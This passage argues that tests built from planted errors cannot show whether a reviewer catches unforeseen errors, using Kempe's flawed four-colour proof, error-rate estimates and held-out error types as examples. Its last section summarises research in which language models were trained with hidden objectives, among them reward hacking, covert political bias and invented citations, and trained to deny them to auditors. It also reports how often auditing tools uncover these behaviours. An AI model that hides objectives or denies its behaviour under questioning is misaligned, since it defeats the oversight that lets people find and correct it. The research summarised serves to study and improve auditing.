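1. To plant an error, a tester has to know what it is.
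2. So the test contains only kinds of error that the tester has thought of.
3. The reviewer's detection rate for those kinds shows nothing about other kinds, unless skill at finding one kind carries over to another.
4. So even a perfect score, on its own, doesn't show that the reviewer would catch a kind of error the tester didn't think of.

Testers can plant errors that nobody thought of in advance. A mutation tool can delete a line of code at random, and in Sonwane and colleagues' experiment, Claude broke programs by accident. But the tester still needs some way to tell that the result is wrong, such as a test that fails, so an error that passes every available check never gets into the answer key.

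The objection is weakest on whether skill at finding planted errors carries over to errors that cannot be planted. It surely does to some extent, since a referee who understands statistics can spot a misuse that no checklist mentions. The objection is only a reason for testers to gather evidence that skill carries over instead of assuming it.

When Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code their long prompt, it caught 91.1% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, 71.4% of the mathematical errors and 55.6% of the general ones, or about 73% overall. It caught 26.7% of the misrepresented citations. If they had not planted any of those, they might have expected it to catch a similar share of them as of the other errors.

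### Bad designs, unknown errors and matters of judgement

Three classes of error are hard to plant, for different reasons.

A flaw in how a work is conceived affects the whole work. Suppose a study asks whether a new teaching method improves children's mathematical reasoning, but measures this with an exam that children can pass by memorising. Every sentence in the paper could still be true and every calculation correct. To plant this flaw in a sound study, a tester would have to replace the exam, invent new scores and rewrite most of the discussion.

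Litvak's list of error types includes problems with whether a measure captures what it is meant to. A tester can plant a version of this by deleting the evidence that a measure works, or by claiming too much for the measure. But this produces a bad report of a sound study, and a reviewer may be able to spot that without being able to spot an unsound study. A tester could instead write a whole paper around the flaw. Baxt and colleagues wrote their migraine paper from scratch, so this is possible, but it takes far longer than editing an existing paper, and each paper can have only one or two such flaws.

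Nobody can plant a kind of error that nobody has recognised. Expertise doesn't help, because the tester and the reviewer have the same blind spot.

Matters of judgement, such as whether a result is important, have no answer key. Zubeldia and colleagues planted only "objective, localisable" errors and left out significance and novelty, which they considered harder to quantify. Parts of these questions do have answers. For example, a tester could delete a paper's reference to an earlier study with the same result, and the claim to be first would then be false. But the tester can't specify in advance how much a true and new result matters. The best available test is whether the reviewer agrees with experts, who often disagree with each other. Biswas and colleagues did plant flaws in significance, but their human checkers did not always think these flaws were worth mentioning.

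### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. Mathematicians accepted the proof until 1890, when Percy Heawood found that it was wrong.

Dirac, in *Percy John Heawood*, an obituary from 1963, sets out Kempe's reasoning. In slightly simplified form, it goes like this:

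1. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Any map with fewer countries then needs only four.
2. Every map has a country with five or fewer neighbours. Choose one, call it X, and colour all the others with four colours.
3. If X's neighbours use only three colours or fewer, the fourth is free for X. This would mean that the map needed only four colours after all, which contradicts the assumption.
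4. Suppose instead that X has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order. Start at the red neighbour and include every red or green country that you can reach by crossing only red and green countries. This is a red–green chain, and swapping its two colours never makes two neighbouring countries the same colour.
5. If the chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, the swap turns the red neighbour green and frees red for X. If it does, the chain and X form a ring that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. Swapping blue and yellow in the blue neighbour's chain then frees blue.

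All of this is correct. The remaining case is the one in which X has five neighbours, and two of them have the same colour. Call the neighbours A to E, in order around X. Kempe first looked for a single swap that would free a colour. Sometimes there isn't one, because a blue–green chain connects A to C and a blue–yellow chain connects A to D. The first chain stops B's red–yellow chain from reaching D, and the second stops E's red–green chain from reaching C. So Kempe swapped the colours in both B's chain and E's chain:

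| Neighbour of X | Colour before | Colour Kempe expected afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | blue | blue |
| B | red | yellow |
| C | green | green |
| D | yellow | yellow |
| E | red | green |

Red would then be free for X, and the proof would be complete.

Either swap is fine by itself, but the two may not work together. A yellow country in B's chain can border a green country in E's chain. The first swap turns the yellow country red and the second turns the green one red, leaving two red countries side by side. Sipka's *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem* shows that this happens in the map Heawood published. Heawood wrote that "either transposition prevents the other from being of any avail". Making one swap after the other doesn't help, because after the first, E's red–green chain can extend as far as C, so the second swap turns E green but also turns C red.

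The problem can't arise with four neighbours because Kempe then needed only one swap. With five neighbours, he needed two, and the two chains share a colour. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, summarises the flaw as making two colour changes at once, which is not valid in general.

### What a tester could have planted in 1880

Suppose a journal editor in 1880 wanted to test mathematics referees with Kempe's paper, which everyone thought was sound. The editor could have planted many errors. Changing "five or fewer neighbours" to "four or fewer" would have made step 2 false. Leaving out the case in which the red–green chain reaches the green neighbour would have created a gap in step 5. Changing a colour in one of the swaps would have freed the wrong colour.

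A good referee could have caught all of these and still approved the proof. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, William Story read the paper closely enough before publication to make some simplifications. Kempe returned to the proof twice and published improved versions. Arthur Cayley, who had put the problem to the London Mathematical Society in 1878, did not raise it there again.

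The editor could not have planted the flaw in the five-neighbour case, because it was already there, and the answer key would have listed that case as correct. A referee who found the flaw and objected to the double swap would have got no credit, and the editor would probably have recorded the objection as a false alarm.

The flaw in Kempe's proof may have been of a known kind. An editor in 1880 could have understood that two steps can be valid separately but not together, and could have planted an error of that kind in another proof. Described more broadly, Kempe's mistake was a conclusion that doesn't follow, a kind of error as old as mathematics. Whether a test covers a kind of error therefore depends on how broadly the tester defines the kinds.

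Testers who define error categories broadly still have to assume that skill at catching one kind of error carries over to another, but within a category instead of between categories. If the only category is "conclusions that don't follow", a tester can say that the test covers Kempe's error, but only by assuming that a referee who catches a missing case would also catch an invalid double swap.

Mathematicians of the time were capable of finding the flaw. Charles de la Vallée Poussin also pointed it out in 1896, apparently without having read Heawood. Sipka suggests two reasons why it took 11 years to be found. Kempe's 16 diagrams were simple and never showed the method applied to a complicated map, and the paper was almost entirely prose, which made it hard to check. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) adds that another false proof of the theorem, by Peter Guthrie Tait, also stood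 for 11 years.

Someone who didn't suspect the flaw could still have exposed it by carrying out Kempe's procedure on many complicated maps, because sooner or later two neighbouring countries would have ended up the same colour. This check requires no list of known errors, and it would be effective today because a computer can do the colouring. But it works only because Kempe's proof contains a procedure that someone can run. Kempe's conclusion is true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976, so no map could have contradicted it.

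Since 1890, anyone has been able to use Kempe's proof as a known-answer test with a natural error. Dirac uses it this way in the obituary, where he invites readers to look for the defect before he explains it. He also tells them which sentence contains it, so their task is far easier than Story's was.

### Litvak's estimate of how common each type is

Litvak's proposal for working out the natural mix of errors shows the same limit in numbers. If a reviewer finds *n* errors of a certain type in real papers, and its detection rate on planted errors of that type is *d*, the estimated number of errors of that type is

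*N* = *n* / *d*

If a reviewer detects half of all errors of a given type and has found ten, the estimated total is 20. This is Mills's method for counting software bugs, applied separately to each type of error.

Take an invented set of papers and an invented reviewer:

| Type of error | Detection rate on planted errors | Found in real papers | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 0.8 | 40 | 50 |
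| Methodological | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| Conceptual | 0.1 | 3 | 30 |
| A type the reviewer never catches | 0 | 0 | undefined |

After the correction, conceptual errors make up 30% of the estimated total for the first three types, compared with 6% of the errors found. The reviewer's overall detection rate for those three types is 53%.

The last row gives zero divided by zero. The papers could contain zero errors of that type or a thousand, and the reviewer would find none either way. If there are 100, the overall detection rate is about 27% instead of 53%. Reviewing more papers wouldn't narrow this down, because the reviewer would find none in those either. This is why Litvak thinks the method probably won't work yet.

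The tester in this example at least knows that the fourth type exists. A type that nobody has thought of has no row in the table, so the estimate looks complete. An editor who made such a table for mathematics in 1880 would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

The estimate is also unreliable for error types that the reviewer catches only occasionally. Suppose the rate of 0.1 for conceptual errors comes from catching one of ten planted ones. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.25% to 44%, so the three conceptual errors found could imply a total between 7 and about 1,200.

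False alarms make the estimate too high because the formula counts every report as a real error. A tester should first multiply *n* by the reviewer's precision. If only one in three of the conceptual errors the reviewer reported is real, the estimate falls from 30 to 10.

### Planters with different expertise

One way to answer the objection is to bring in planters who know things the reviewers don't. A statistician and a surgeon would plant different errors in the same clinical trial, and a test with both sets would cover more than either could think of alone. If reviewers did as well on the surgeon's errors as on the statistician's, that would be some evidence that their skill carries over from one kind of error to another.

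Replacing one AI planter with another may add less variety. *GRACE* (2026), a test of whether models reason faithfully from a given text, sorts errors into eight categories based on criticisms written by one model, Qwen3.5-27B. When a model from another company, Gemma-4-31B, criticised the same reasoning, its criticisms fitted the same categories, though in different proportions. Some agreement was inevitable because both models were given the same errors, but the result gives little reason to expect that a second model would produce errors the first one missed.

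Even a varied group of planters can draw only on what its members know. Pooling their knowledge would help with errors that are familiar in one field and unknown in another, which may well be the larger problem in practice. It would not have helped with the error in Kempe's proof unless the group had happened to include someone like Heawood.

### Error types held back from training

A developer can test directly whether an AI reviewer's skill carries over to new types of error by leaving some types out of its training. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with a 7-billion-parameter model that looks for security flaws in code. They trained it on examples in which larger models reasoned about a program before giving a verdict, and held back some classes of flaw for testing.

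In Python, the model scored 0.719 on classes it had not trained on and 0.723 on the full set. In C, it scored slightly higher on the unseen classes (0.776 against 0.737). A version trained without the reasoning did much worse on unseen classes, with drops of 37.6% in Python and 12.9% in C. So skill can carry over almost completely to unseen classes, at least if the model learns to work out what a program does instead of matching patterns.

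Nie and colleagues suggest that this is because many security flaws have a similar underlying logic. If so, the result is less informative about errors that don't. The held-back classes were also missing only from the model's special training. Security experts had already named and described them, and the original model had probably been trained on some of those descriptions. A stronger result is that a system built around the model found 15 previously unknown security flaws in current versions of five popular projects. Nobody had planted these flaws, though they may all have been new examples of familiar kinds.

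Results from another field are more mixed. In *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025) trained a system called SEEED to sort chatbots' mistakes by type, including types left out of its training. The table shows its accuracy on three collections of conversations when half of the types were left out.

| Collection | Types seen in training | Types held back |
|---|---|---|
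| FEDI-Error | 48% | 22% |
| ABCEval | 67% | 62% |
| Soda-Eval | 49% | 30% |

With a different share of the types held back, SEEED did better on the unseen types in ABCEval (68% against 46%), so how well skill carries over seems to depend on which types the developer leaves out. These scores also measure whether the system groups mistakes correctly, which is a different task from noticing them. A reviewer might see that an answer is wrong without being able to name the kind of mistake.

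Skill at catching artificial errors may not carry over even to the same type of error in a new setting. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026), a small critic trained on artificial errors got better at noticing when a model had misread a table, as long as the model or the collection of questions was familiar. When the subject was different or the model was very different, the training made the critic worse at this.

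Holding back one type of error at a time would show a developer how far performance usually drops on a new type. A small drop for every type would be evidence against the objection. But this experiment can only use types that somebody has recognised. Unrecognised errors are probably harder than average, because reviewers have been missing them, so the drop for held-back types likely underestimates the drop for unknown ones.

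### Hidden objectives in AI models

Another reply is to have one team plant the error and another team look for it without being told what kind it is. Anthropic tried this in a 2025 experiment, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. One team trained a hidden objective into a language model, and four other teams tried to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded, and describes the objective as reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a model's answers are scored.

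This is good evidence that people can find a planted problem without a list of possibilities. However, the test covered only one objective in one model, and a team can't repeat it once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues got around this by using an AI investigator, which starts afresh each time. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

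The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool uses a second model to write varied opening passages, which the model under investigation then continues outside the usual chat format.

Sheshadri and colleagues also varied how they planted the behaviours, training half of the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and half on fictional documents that described it. They also used two methods of training models not to confess. The investigator's average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training.

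The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easier group of models, but on the harder group no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who had tested the tool only on the easier models would have badly overestimated it. This is a strong reason for a separate team to change how errors are planted without telling the people who build the reviewer. In this study, the same researchers planted the behaviours and built the tools, and they had used six of the 14 behaviours during development.

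Some planting methods also leave clues. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studies false facts planted in models by training them on artificial documents. It reports that asking a model whether it has any surprising beliefs often reveals the planted fact, because the documents tended to describe that fact as surprising. An investigator who relied on this question would do well in the test but learn nothing about a model whose false belief came from ordinary training.

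Knowing about some problems can make an investigator worse at finding others. One tool gave the investigator summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program whose standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage. With these summaries, the investigator more often noticed when a model agreed with users who were wrong (41 of 64 attempts, up from 17). But it less often noticed that a model was withholding information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60), and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. It asked the models fewer questions of its own, and many of those questions were about ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

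These experiments partly answer the objection by showing that an investigator can find a problem it was not told to look for. This is evidence that skill carries over from one known problem to another. But in every case somebody had thought of the behaviour and trained the model to show it. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such narrow training may make a behaviour easier to find than one that develops more diffusely.

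They also note that their models may already have had problems before anyone planted any. An investigator that used all ten guesses on real but unplanted problems would have failed the test, much as a referee in 1880 would have lost marks for objecting to Kempe's double swap.
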